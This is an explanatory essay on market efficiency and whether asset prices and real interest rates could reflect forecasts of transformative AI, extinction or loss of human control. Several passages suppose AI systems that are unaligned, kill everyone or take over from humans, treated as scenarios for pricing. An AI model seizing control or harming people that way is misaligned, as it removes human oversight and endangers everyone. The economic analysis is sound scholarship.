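# Can markets be efficient and still ignore a coming AI catastrophe?

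## What market efficiency claims and why AI forecasts seem to contradict it

The efficient market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices reflect available information, so no one can expect to beat the market without taking more risk. It came out of research on share prices in the 1950s and 1960s, and it is the main argument for index funds, which hold a whole market instead of trying to pick winners. In recent years economists have also applied the hypothesis to forecasts of transformative AI. The term covers both economic change as large as the industrial revolution, such as growth rising to 30% a year, and the end of human control or human life. Some AI researchers forecast one of these outcomes within years, but market prices do not appear to reflect either. If prices reflect available information, this looks like evidence against the forecasts.

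Most of the argument concerns shares and bonds. A share is part-ownership of a company and entitles its holder to part of whatever the company pays out, with nothing guaranteed. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, in which a government or company promises fixed payments on fixed dates. Inflation reduces what fixed payments can buy, so economists prefer to look at the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. They measure it using government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices (in the United States, Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS). Bond prices and interest rates move in opposite directions. A promise of $100 in thirty years, in today's purchasing power, costs about $55 when the real rate is 2% and about $23 when it is 5%. The prices of long-term bonds therefore change a lot when investors revise their expectations about the coming decades.

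### The three forms of the hypothesis

The standard statement of the efficient market hypothesis comes from the economist Eugene Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which calls a market efficient if its prices always "fully reflect" available information. Fama sorted tests of the hypothesis into three forms, according to what information counts as available. The weak form covers only past prices. If it holds, traders cannot use a share's price history to earn more than the share's risk justifies. The semi-strong form covers all public information, such as earnings reports and announcements of stock splits, and by extension any published forecast about AI. The strong form adds private information, including what a company's managers know and have not disclosed.

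Fama found no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong one, but he called the hypothesis an extreme benchmark that he did not expect to be literally true. In a later paper with the same title, *Efficient Capital Markets*, Fama (1991) reported clearer evidence that company insiders have information that prices do not reflect.

An efficient market can still fail to foresee what happens. The finance economist John Cochrane wrote in Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize* that such a market "is not supposed to be clairvoyant", and that it can have crashes so long as no one could have predicted them. Suppose the evidence justifies a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. If investors set prices accordingly, they made no error, even if the catastrophe comes. If they instead priced in a 0.1% chance,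 they made an error whether or not it comes.

### Two claims under one name

The word "efficient" covers two claims, which the economist Richard Thaler separated in a 2002 debate with Burton Malkiel of Princeton, reported by Knowledge at Wharton. The first, which Thaler called "No Free Lunch," is that investors cannot easily predict prices, so they cannot easily make money by trying. The second, which he called "The Price Is Right," is that an asset's price equals its intrinsic value, or at least the best estimate of it. Thaler largely accepted the first claim but denied that the second follows from it.

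Malkiel's best evidence came from professional fund managers, who have a strong incentive to exploit wrong prices. Over 10, 15 and 20 years the median American mutual fund had trailed the S&P 500 share index by about two percentage points, and the twenty best funds of the 1970s fell behind the index in the 1980s. Thaler answered with a pricing error that could be shown by arithmetic alone. In 1999 the electronics company 3Com decided to spin off Palm, its maker of handheld computers. It kept 95% of Palm's shares and announced that its shareholders would probably receive about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share, so the two prices should have moved together. On Palm's first day of trading its price rose sharply and 3Com's fell. Malkiel agreed that this was an error, and said that he had tried to bet against Palm but could not borrow the shares to do it. The price was wrong even though he,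 at least, could not profit from it. Malkiel thought such cases were very small. Thaler thought they were signs of a much larger problem, and pointed to the internet bubble of the late 1990s.

A whole market could in principle be mispriced in the same hard-to-detect way. Fama's 1991 review describes a model, due to Robert Shiller and Lawrence Summers, in which prices wander far from value and return slowly. If a share worth $100 trades at $130 and the gap closes by 5% a year, someone who bets against it gains about $1.50 in the first year, or a little over 1% of the price. Share prices commonly swing by 20% in a year, so a statistician would need roughly a thousand years of data to tell so small a drift from chance. Tests over longer horizons are more likely to detect it, and at first they seemed to. But Fama and Kenneth French found that the pattern in three- to five-year returns vanished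 once they left out 1926 to 1940, which leaves the model possible but hard to confirm.

Anyone who reads a market price as a forecast about AI assumes that the price is right. But the poor record of fund managers supports only the claim that investors can't reliably beat the market without taking extra risk.

### Why prices cannot contain everything

There is also a theoretical reason why prices don't fully reflect available information. In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that no one would pay for information that prices already revealed. Their model has a safe asset and a risky one. Traders can pay to learn part of the risky asset's return, but no one can foresee the rest. Traders who don't pay can still infer something from the price, since informed buying pushes it up, but random changes in the asset's supply make this signal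 less reliable.

When more traders pay for information, the price reveals more of it to everyone else, so paying for it is worth less. The market settles where informed traders, after their costs, do no better than uninformed ones, a state Grossman and Stiglitz called an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium". A price that revealed everything could not last, because each informed trader would stop paying and read the price instead. Once they all stopped, the price would reveal nothing, and someone could profit by becoming informed again unless the information were very expensive.

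In the version they solved exactly, the share of the learnable information that the price fails to carry is

(e^(2ac) − 1) / n

where *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, *c* is the cost of the information, and *n* is the ratio of learnable to unforeseeable variation in the return. With *n* equal to 1 and *ac* equal to 0.05, the price misses about a tenth. Raise the cost fourfold and it misses about half. Judging an AI forecast takes scarce expertise, which raises *c*, and much about AI may be unforeseeable by anyone, which lowers *n*. Both widen the gap. With *n* still equal to 1, the gap is complete at seven times the original cost: no trader finds the information worth buying, and the price carries none of it. So the model does allow a price that ignores everything knowable about AI, but only where learning it costs more than it would be worth even to the first trader who paid.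 At lower costs the price lags behind the experts without ignoring them.

Grossman and Stiglitz said they meant to redefine efficiency, not destroy it. In 1991, Fama accepted much of their point. He called the extreme version of efficiency "surely false" and thought the economist Michael Jensen's weaker version was more sensible. In that version, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on it would cost more than it earns.

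### The joint hypothesis problem

Fama thought the joint hypothesis problem was a more serious obstacle. Showing that a price is wrong requires a model of the right price, so every test of market efficiency also tests that model. If the test fails, the market may be inefficient or the model may be wrong.

Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide Over Market Efficiency* explains the problem using the standard textbook model, the capital asset pricing model. It relates the return investors should expect from a share to its beta, which measures how strongly the share moves with the whole market. If safe bonds pay 2%, the market as a whole pays five points more, and a share has a beta of 0.8, the share's expected return should be 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6%. But suppose the share sells for $100 and investors on average receive $110 a year later, a return of 10%. For a 6% return, the price should have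 been $103.77. Perhaps buyers overlooked a bargain. Or perhaps the share tends to collapse just when people lose their jobs, a risk that beta does not capture, and investors want four more points for bearing it. Even a long record of 10% returns would be consistent with both explanations.

Fama concluded that precise inferences about the degree of efficiency "are likely to remain impossible". He made a partial exception for event studies, which measure how prices move in the days around a piece of news. A normal return of 10% a year comes to about 0.04% per trading day, so the choice of model for normal returns hardly matters over a few days.

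This problem arises in the AI debate. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that real interest rates were too low for a world about to be transformed by AI, they needed a model of how high rates would be if investors expected that transformation.

### How a price combines odds and need

Modern finance writes nearly all such models in one form. Campbell (2014), in *Empirical Asset Pricing*, sets it out:

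price = expected value of (stochastic discount factor × payoff)

The stochastic discount factor is the weight the market puts today on a dollar in each possible future. It is high in futures where people are poor, because an extra dollar matters more to them, and low in futures where they are rich. In the usual model, it equals a patience factor times the ratio of the value of an extra dollar of spending in that future to its value now.

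A world with two possible futures is enough to see it work. The figures below are invented.

| | Good year | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 90% | 10% |
| Stochastic discount factor | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Price today of $1 paid only in that future | $0.81 | $0.17 |
| Payoff of a safe bond | $1 | $1 |
| Payoff of a share | $120 | $40 |

The bond costs 0.81 + 0.17 = $0.98, so the real interest rate is about 2%. The share costs 0.81 × 120 + 0.17 × 40 = $104. Its average payoff is $112, so its expected return is about 7.7%. The gap of five to six percentage points is the equity premium, the extra return investors require for holding shares. They require it here because the share pays badly in the year when they most need money.

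The third row of the table matters most for AI. An observer of the market sees at best the 17 cents. That price fits a 10% chance of a slump with a weight of 1.7, a 5% chance with a weight of 3.4, or a 17% chance with a weight of 1. Campbell calls this mixture of probability and weight "util-prob", a term he takes from Paul Samuelson. To work out the probability of a future from a price, we must already know how much people would value money in that future. We have some history to go on for slumps but none for transformative AI, so the weight could fall almost anywhere. It could be low if everyone becomes enormously rich, high if a disaster leaves poor survivors, and zero if no one remains to spend the money.

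### Three claims in conflict

The puzzle consists of three claims, each with something in its favour.

- (A) Prices reflect available information.
- (B) The available information implies a large chance of transformative or catastrophic AI soon.
- (C) Prices show no trace of it.

The case for B grew stronger in November 2026. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Five days after that report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shortened the forecasts of the AI Futures Project. Its forecasters now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on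 the best human researchers working without AI. Previously, the most bullish of them had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. The group also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at 35 to 65%, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or of a government's overthrow.

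Other observers are skeptical of these numbers. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz gave somewhat less than even odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and considered a loss of control that year realistic but unlikely. Mother Jones described a takeover within months as an outlier view even among people who worry about AI, and said many premises behind the longer-range fears were hotly contested. Anthropic had also redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary. If the case for B rests on data that only Anthropic's staff and METR's four visiting researchers have seen, a market can ignore it and still be efficient in the semi-strong sense.

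Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, two weeks after the METR report, and investors bid them 17% above the offer price.

The three claims conflict only if we also assume that investors who expected transformative AI would trade in a way that moved some price. So there are four ways to resolve the conflict, by rejecting any one of the three claims or by rejecting this assumption.

Someone who trusts markets will reject B, because thousands of investors with a lot of money at stake can read the same forecasts and have not acted as if they believed them. According to Fama's 1970 paper, disagreement about what the evidence means does not make a market inefficient unless some investors can consistently make better judgments about it than those reflected in prices. On this view, the forecasters have yet to show that they can.

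Someone who trusts the forecasters will reject A. Few investors have studied AI closely, the evidence is unprecedented and hard to assess, and those who do understand it may lack the money or patience to correct the price.

C may also be false, and prices may already slightly reflect the prospect of transformative AI. The high value of AI companies or part of the level of long-term interest rates might be a sign of this, though both also move for unrelated reasons.

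The remaining way to resolve the contradiction is to drop the assumption that joins the three claims. The Business Times called buying Anthropic shares "both perverse and sensible," reasoning that buyers will profit if the fears are overblown, and that nothing, including their losses, will matter if the fears are right. An investor convinced that everyone will die next year has little reason to prefer cash to shares, so a market full of such investors might look much like this one. This argument does not apply to explosive growth or to a disaster with survivors, because people would still have uses for money. Calm prices could therefore be evidence against a forecast of an economic boom but not against a forecast of extinction.

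## How prices treat a future in which no one is left to be paid

An investor who expects everyone to die next year may not care whether to hold cash or shares, but should save less and spend more now. An extinction forecast could therefore affect interest rates in an efficient market without affecting the price of one asset relative to another.

Both effects come from the stochastic discount factor, the market's weight on a dollar in each possible future. After extinction the weight is zero, so anything an asset would pay then adds nothing to its price. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, note that finance theory normally rules out a weight of zero. If a future had zero weight, investors could get claims on money in that future for free, and they would accumulate them until the price rose. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because no one would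 want a claim that pays only after it.

People can care about avoiding extinction even when asset prices don't reflect the risk. American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, and Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that a person should then be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The same person would pay nothing for a bond that comes due after everyone has died. Asset prices depend on how useful money would be in a given future, which can be very different from how much people want to avoid that future.

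Ordinary death doesn't have the same effect, because people who may die next year can leave their savings to their children. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) compared the two risks and found that extinction risk must be included in the discount rate and makes people more impatient, whereas people can partly or fully hedge their own mortality by having children. Ordinary mortality can still affect markets. In a model by Modena et al. (2026), risky assets tend to have lower prices when mortality is higher.

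### What cancels and what does not

Suppose people consume the same amount every year and value a dollar next year at 98 cents today. A safe bond that pays $1 in a year costs $0.98, so the real interest rate is 1/0.98 − 1, or 2.0%. If there is also a fixed chance each year that humanity dies out, next year's dollar is still worth 98 cents today if people survive, but nothing if they don't, so the bond's price is 0.98 times the chance of survival.

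| Yearly extinction risk | Price of $1 next year | Real interest rate | Price of $1 a year for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.980 | 2.0% | $49.0 |
| 1% | $0.970 | 3.1% | $32.6 |
| 10% | $0.882 | 13.4% | $7.5 |

The last column represents a share with a constant dividend. A yearly risk of 1% cuts its value by a third because the risk recurs every year, so a payment due in 70 years has only an even chance of reaching anyone.

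The higher interest rate raises the return lenders get if they survive, but not their average return. A bond that yields 3.1% if people survive, and has a 1% chance of paying no one, has an expected return of about 2%.

In the invented economy with a good year and a slump, a safe bond cost $0.98 and a share cost $104. If both futures now carry the same 10% chance of extinction, the bond falls to $0.88 and the share to $93.60. Each has lost a tenth of its value, so the loss cancels out of the ratio and the share still costs about 106 times as much as the bond. An investor who looked only at the price of shares relative to bonds would not see that anything had changed.

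This holds only for payments due on the same date. A yearly risk of 1% lowers the price of a one-year bond by 1% but the price of a thirty-year bond by 26%, so long-dated assets get cheaper relative to short-dated ones.

A dispute in 2022 depended on the difference between relative prices and price levels. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Peter Berezin, chief global strategist at the investment research firm BCA Research, put the chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war within a year at 10%. He still advised investors to stay bullish on shares and, from a purely financial perspective, to "largely ignore existential risk", since nothing could hedge it. The economist Willem Buiter (2022) agreed that nothing could hedge an apocalypse but rejected Berezin's conclusion. The fair value of a share depends on all the profits it might bring, so a chance of no profits has to lower it. That chance also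 lowers the value of government debt, because even the safest bonds would default in an apocalypse.

Each was partly right. If the danger lasts only one year, a 10% risk of war should cut the share in the table from $49 to $44.10 and raise the one-year interest rate to 13.4%. Once prices have adjusted, shares and bonds both return 13.4% if there is no war, and Berezin's investors lose nothing by ignoring the risk. If prices haven't adjusted, as Buiter suspected, savers earn 2% for taking a 10% chance of losing everything. Spending more and saving less would help them, but switching from shares to bonds wouldn't.

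The cancellation also requires extinction to be equally likely whatever the assets would otherwise have paid, which is doubtful for AI companies. Suppose an AI company will pay $200 if its technology succeeds and $50 if it stalls, with even odds. Its shares are worth 125 times as much as a bond that pays $1. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that success kills everyone, while a stall is harmless. The overall extinction risk is 10%, but all of it comes from futures in which the company does well, so its shares drop to about 117 times the price of the bond. If investors linked extinction to AI success, the price of AI shares relative to bonds would therefore partly reflect that risk. But the same price could also result from investors simply thinking success a little less likely.

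### Disasters that leave survivors

A disaster with survivors pushes interest rates the other way. Keep the same economy, drop the extinction risk, and add a 1% chance that everyone's consumption halves next year. How much this matters depends on risk aversion, which in this kind of model measures how quickly an extra dollar gains value as people get poorer. With risk aversion of 3, halving consumption makes an extra dollar 2³ = 8 times as valuable. The price of a safe bond becomes

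0.98 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 8) = $1.049

The bond now costs more than it will pay, and the real interest rate is about −4.6%. So a 1% chance of extinction raises the rate by about one point, while a 1% chance of a survivable halving of consumption lowers it by more than six. People accept a loss on the bond in ordinary years to have money if consumption halves. This fear raises share prices less than bond prices. If the dividend halves along with consumption, a claim on next year's dividend has an expected return of about −1.4%, which leaves an equity premium of roughly three points. Under extinction risk alone, the premium in this example is zero.

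Economists worked this out while trying to explain why shares had returned so much more than bonds. In 1985 Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott showed that a standard model could produce only a tiny equity premium. Thomas Rietz proposed in 1988 that investors were allowing for rare disasters, but few economists accepted the idea until Robert Barro revived it. Barro's *Rare Events and the Equity Premium* (2005) began with a model without disasters, in which safe assets returned 9.3% and shares only a tenth of a point more. The actual gap in rich countries had been about seven points. The model's safe rate is high because its economy grows by 2.5% a year, and people who expect to be richer are less keen to save. Adding a 1% yearly chance that output halves lowered the safe rate to 2.6% and raised the premium to 3.4 points.

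These results depend heavily on how severe the disaster is. When Barro assumed that a disaster left output at 40% of its former level, the safe rate fell to −4.3% and the premium rose to 8.1 points. When he assumed that it left output at 75%, the premium was only half a point.

Many economists had doubted that disasters were frequent or large enough for Rietz's argument, so Barro counted them in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006). Across 35 countries in the twentieth century, GDP per head fell by 15% or more on 60 occasions, a chance of about 1.7% per country per year, and the largest fall was 64%. *Variable Rare Disasters* (Gabaix, 2012) lets the severity of a possible disaster vary over time, so that prices rise and fall with investors' fears even in years without a disaster.

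Tests of these models on calm periods run into the peso problem, in which investors reasonably fear an event that never occurs in the data. The name comes from the Mexican peso, which lost much of its value in 1976 after years in which Mexican interest rates had been above American ones. Before the devaluation, those rates looked like a mistake. The distortion is small in Barro's main example, where shares return 6.0% on average over a full history and 6.5% over a stretch without disasters. Extinction is the extreme case, because no one will ever have data that includes it. If a 1% extinction risk raises bond yields by a point to 3.1%, anyone who survives to check will find that the bonds paid 3.1%, and will not be able to show from the data that the extra point was compensation for a real danger.

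Barro's 2005 model also includes an event that ends the world. The yearly probability of this event raises the return on safe assets and the return on shares by the same amount, so it does not change the equity premium. A general default, in which owners lose their rights to all assets, has the same effect on prices, so markets would price extinction and expropriation alike.

Government debt can also lose its value in a disaster that people survive. Barro's 2006 paper reports that in the Great Depression, government bills returned an average of 7.5% a year after inflation, while shares lost 15.3%. In the countries whose economies collapsed during the Second World War, shares lost 13.5% a year and bills lost 18.0%, mostly because of inflation. Fear of a disaster like the wartime collapses would lower interest rates much less, since investors could not count on bonds to hold their value.

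If a catastrophe would destroy only one country, investors elsewhere can still price it. Reinhart and Reinhart, in *The Fear Factor in Today's Interest Rates*, argued that tension over North Korea was holding down American rates because investors wanted assets that would keep their value. The Diff's *How Should You Trade a Nuclear War?* describes foreign fund managers who would sell South Korean or Indian shares if war threatened, and argues that local investors would be prudent to buy them. Locals would have no use for money if their country were destroyed, so the lower price is a bargain to them. In a global extinction, no foreign investors would survive to benefit from having sold.

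### Using two bonds to test for extinction fears

Extinction risk lowers the prices of payments due on the same date by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the ratio between them. Andrews and Farboodi used this in a test that compared ordinary US Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones due on the same day. Suppose a ten-year ordinary bond yields 4% and a linked one 2%. A promise of one dollar then costs about $0.676 on the ordinary bond and $0.820 on the linked one, where the dollar is adjusted for inflation, so the ratio of the prices is 0.82. If investors start to fear a yearly extinction risk of 1% and their other expectations stay the same, the prices fall to about $0.611 and $0.742. Both yields rise by about a point, but the ratio stays at 0.82. If investors instead come to expect half a point less inflation each year, the ordinary bond gains value, the linked one doesn't, and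 the ratio rises to about 0.86.

A change in the ratio therefore means that investors have changed their minds about something other than the chance that money will become worthless. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio moved at long maturities in the weeks around AI model releases, so changing fears of extinction cannot fully explain the change in yields.

The reasoning works in only one direction. An unchanged ratio wouldn't show that extinction risk had moved the prices, because greater patience among savers also changes both in proportion. There is also a gap like the one revealed by the AI company's shares. If investors thought extinction was more likely in futures that would otherwise have had low inflation, a rise in extinction risk would remove more of those futures than of others and move the ratio by itself. Andrews and Farboodi concede a similar problem in the separate model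 they use to quantify their results. It treats growth and the end of asset markets as independent, but more powerful AI might well bring both.

### Which AI outcomes could show in prices

Sudden extinction is the case closest to the worked example. Even in an efficient market, the risk of it could have no effect on the price of shares relative to bonds, or of almost any asset relative to another with the same payment date. AI shares are an exception to the extent that investors link extinction to AI success. The risk should still lower the price of all long-dated assets and raise real interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) expect rates to rise at the maturities that match the period of danger. If investors thought the risk would begin in five years, the yield on a twenty-year bond would rise, but the yield on a two-year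 bond would stay the same.

Extinction with warning could leave more signs in prices than extinction without warning, because markets would be open during the warning. If investors learned for certain that the world would end just after next year's payments, a share that pays $1 a year would fall from $49 to about $0.98, the value of its one remaining dividend, while a one-year bond would keep its price. Someone who had bought the right to sell shares at $49 could use it, collect from a counterparty who was still alive, and spend the money in the time left. Investors who expected a warning would therefore value such options and short-dated bonds. The longer the expected warning, the more this case resembles an ordinary crash. A warning of a few hours would probably be too short for anyone to settle a trade.

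If humans lose control to AI systems but survive, the effect on prices depends on what happens to property. If all ownership lapses, Barro's equivalence applies and prices behave as they would under extinction, even though billions of people may still be alive. If ownership continues but most people become poorer, investors put a high weight on money in that future, as they do for a survivable disaster. They would then bid up whatever property they expected to be recognised under the new order, whether government bonds, gold, land or shares in the companies that built the systems. Of all the bad AI outcomes, loss of control with continued ownership should have the clearest effect on relative prices, but the direction is hard to predict because no one knows which claims would survive.

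The fourth outcome is a world so rich that no one gains anything from another dollar. In Andrews and Farboodi's model, this has exactly the same effect on prices as extinction, because an extra dollar is worth nothing in either case. An observer who saw interest rates rise for this reason could not tell which of the two investors expected. But an extra dollar is worth exactly nothing only if nothing scarce remains for sale, which is a very strong condition. Rapid growth short of that lowers the dollar's value without eliminating it. If consumption rises by 30% in a year and risk aversion is 3, an extra dollar is still worth 46% as much as before.

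Growth of this kind does affect relative prices. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, modelled uncertain AI booms using the spending plans of five large technology companies. In their model, the equity premium rose by about three points and the safe rate by only about half a point, even though expected long-run growth was about 7% a year. The premium rises because shares pay most in the booms, when people need money least.

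### The missing counterparty

Insurance contracts and derivatives can't reveal a risk of extinction that ordinary asset prices don't show, as The Economist explained in a September 2026 column that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*. Even someone who knew the odds of extinction would gain little from protection sold by "counterparties that will not be around to pay up."

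No one would buy a contract that pays $1 million if humanity dies out within a year, because no buyer could collect. A seller would accept any price, since they would never have to pay out. The contract is worth nothing whether the chance of extinction is 0.1% or 50%, so its price carries no information about that chance. The column adds that after an AI takeover the natural counterparties would be the AI systems, but they would be hard to negotiate with.

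Someone who expects extinction can still trade on that belief by borrowing money today, spending it, and repaying only if the world is still there. Most end-of-the-world bets work the same way. The loan needs no payment after the catastrophe, so its price can depend on the odds of extinction. If enough people want to borrow for this reason, or stop saving, interest rates have to rise until lenders are willing to supply the money. Real interest rates are therefore the main place to look for a fear of sudden extinction in an efficient market.

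The effect of extinction risk on bond prices would be hard to identify. In the worked example, people who value next year's dollar at 98 cents and see a 1% risk of extinction will pay about 97 cents for a bond, but so will people who see no risk and are slightly less patient. A small fear of a milder disaster can also hide the effect completely. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the interest rate from 2.0% to 3.1%, but the rate returns to 2.0% if investors also see a one-in-700 chance that consumption halves. That added fear would raise the equity premium by only about half a point, which no one could distinguish from the ordinary movement of share prices.

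Most people who think AI could kill everyone also think it could cause disasters that leave survivors, and they would usually consider those at least as likely. If investors shared these views and trusted governments to repay their debts, real interest rates could be well below 2%. We could then learn little from low rates about whether the market had ignored extinction.

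## Whether expected transformative AI must raise interest rates

According to Chow and colleagues, we can learn a great deal from low rates. In their January 2023 post they argued that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real interest rates, whether they thought it would go well or badly. The argument has four steps:

- Real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.
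- Transformative AI would bring one or the other.
- Long-term real rates are low. The American 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%.
- Markets use information well.

If all four steps hold, transformative AI is unlikely within the next 30 to 50 years. Someone who accepts the first three and still expects it soon has to conclude that markets are wrong, and could try to profit from that. Most of the economists who have replied dispute the first step.

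### Why growth and extinction both raise the rate

The first step rests on a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here *r* is the real interest rate over some period and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption. The number σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to fluctuating consumption, and in the usual model it equals risk aversion. People discount the future at the rate ρ, which includes the chance that they won't be alive to see it.

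People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save, and some reason to borrow and spend while they are still comparatively poor. With fewer savers and more borrowers, the interest rate rises until enough people are willing to lend. Chow and colleagues assume that people discount future well-being by 1% a year (ρ), and they set σ, which determines how strongly growth affects the interest rate, at 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. No real rate in their data exceeds 5%.

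A 1% yearly risk of extinction raises ρ, and with it the interest rate, by about one percentage point, as in the worked example with the safe bond. The rule also holds up under some complications. In the paper that grew out of the post, Chow and colleagues reviewed models in which people can't insure against losing their income, and others in which old and young generations overlap. In the simplest versions of both, the level of the rate is different, but an extra point of growth raises it by the same amount as in the original rule.

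### From timelines to interest rates

The rule assumes that everyone knows how fast the economy will grow. To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues used a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which they smoothed. It gives transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036, and 4% a year after that. They assumed a 15% chance that the AI would be unaligned, which in their model means that everyone dies. The economy grows by 1.8% a year until the AI arrives, then by 30% a year if the AI is aligned.

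In this model, a bond that pays $1 in thirty years costs about $0.43 if nobody expects transformative AI, a real rate of 2.8%. On Cotra's forecast, there is only a 37% chance that thirty years pass without transformative AI, and a dollar keeps its ordinary value only in that case. If everyone is dead, the dollar is worth nothing. If the economy has grown by 30% a year for ten years, people are almost 14 times as rich and an extra dollar is worth about 7% as much. Together, these possibilities lower the bond's price to about $0.18 and raise the rate to 5.9%.

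This also explains an odd result. When Chow and colleagues moved the chance of misalignment from 0 to 100%, the rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. A lender who will be dead and a lender who will be fabulously rich have almost equally little use for the repayment. The date of arrival matters far more:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
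| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (the baseline) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The model's rate without AI was 2.8%, already above the actual 1.6%. Chow and colleagues attributed this to the model's simplicity and said readers should look at the rise in the rate, not its level. They concluded that markets were decisively rejecting forecasts of transformative AI within ten years.

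They also tested a gloomier case, with a 20% chance that growth would stop by 2053, and the rate still rose by 2.1 points. But that is a mild failure, since people would still be as rich as they are today after thirty years without growth. The calibration does not include a future in which people survive but become much poorer.

### How well the evidence supports the rule

Chow and colleagues compared yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields tended to come before faster growth. But the American data start in 1999, so they contain barely one separate 20-year period, and the British data contain fewer than two. Growth in the four countries also moved together, and their populations were ageing throughout.

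Chow and colleagues used surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. When expected long-run growth rose by one percentage point, real interest rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, 0.53 on average. Rates rose in every version of the test, which supports the rule that higher expected growth raises real rates. Changes in expected growth usually accounted for 5% or less of the movement in rates, so other forces dominate in ordinary times. The paper's November 2023 version had an unfinished section that was meant to isolate cause and effect using announcements of new patents.

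If each percentage point of expected growth raises the interest rate by only 0.53 points, then a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would raise it by about 15 points, compared with 28 under the Ramsey rule with σ = 1. That would still be an extraordinary rise, but the estimate extrapolates from ordinary differences in expected growth to a change with no precedent in any bond market.

The evidence on extinction is more indirect. Nobody can measure how the risk has changed over time, so Chow and colleagues used studies of individuals. In Malawi, families saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives. In another Malawian study, people invested more in crops and livestock after researchers corrected their overly gloomy beliefs about how long they would live. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life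 expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

The people in these studies faced their own deaths rather than everyone's. A Malawian parent could leave savings to a child, which should have weakened the effect, but it appeared anyway. However, several of the studies measured schooling or farming, and a few individuals saving less doesn't move a national interest rate.

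The Cold War should be a better test, since nuclear war threatened whole societies, but Chow and colleagues gave two accounts of the evidence. In their post, they wrote that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict saved less. In their paper, they wrote that American surveys linked greater fear to more saving, while a comparison of 19 rich countries suggested the opposite. The two descriptions of the American surveys can't both be right. One of the surveys also had only 431 respondents, too few to settle much.

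### Whether people who fear doom save less

One objection to the extinction half of the argument relies on a rule from card games. A losing player should assume that the cards they need to win will turn up, because their choices only matter if that happens. By this reasoning, people who expect a catastrophe should plan for the futures in which they survive, and running up debts would leave them badly off in those futures.

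The standard model already includes part of this advice. Suppose someone has $100 to last two years, earns no interest and cares equally about both years. With σ at 1, they spend $50 in each. If they learn of a 50% chance of extinction before the second year, they spend about $67 in the first year and save only $33 in case they survive. To keep saving $50, they would have to act as though the risk were zero.

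Many people who fear an AI catastrophe may keep saving anyway, out of habit or because they have never considered what that fear implies for their household budget. Saving can also be rational, because money may help to reduce the danger or survivors may need it badly. Chow and colleagues point to a model in which households ignore the future but financial traders don't, and rates still respond. So this objection weakens the prediction of higher rates most if traders are as inattentive as everyone else, which would cast doubt on market efficiency more than on the Ramsey rule.

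### When growth leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before

Faster growth raises interest rates only if it makes future money less useful. Nicholas Decker raised this objection in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, published in January 2025 on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen's blog. He distinguished growth that lets people buy more of the same things from growth that gives them better things to buy. If goods improve greatly while their prices stay the same, each dollar brings more satisfaction than before, so people would want to save more. Decker concluded that falling interest rates and high saving could be signs that advanced AI is coming.

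Suppose people expect AI to produce a treatment by 2035 that costs a million dollars and adds twenty healthy years to a life. Someone whose income is about to double might still save a lot for it. Such saving could keep interest rates from rising, but only if most growth came in this form and the new goods stayed expensive compared with people's incomes.

Chow and colleagues had already conceded in 2023, citing work by the economist Philip Trammell, that the prospect of aligned AI need not affect real interest rates if new goods keep the value of an extra dollar high. The same is true if people care only about how much they consume compared with their neighbours, since growth that raises everyone's consumption equally would leave no one feeling richer. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise rates, so these exceptions matter most to someone who expects AI to go well.

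### Who gains from the growth

The calibration also assumes a single representative person who gets richer as the economy does. But AI may enrich only a small group, while most people go on saving as before. Chow and colleagues replied that the wealthiest people have the most influence on asset prices, so if a rich minority expects to become far richer, its reluctance to save will largely set the interest rate. They also doubted that an economy could grow by 30% a year without benefits reaching nearly everyone.

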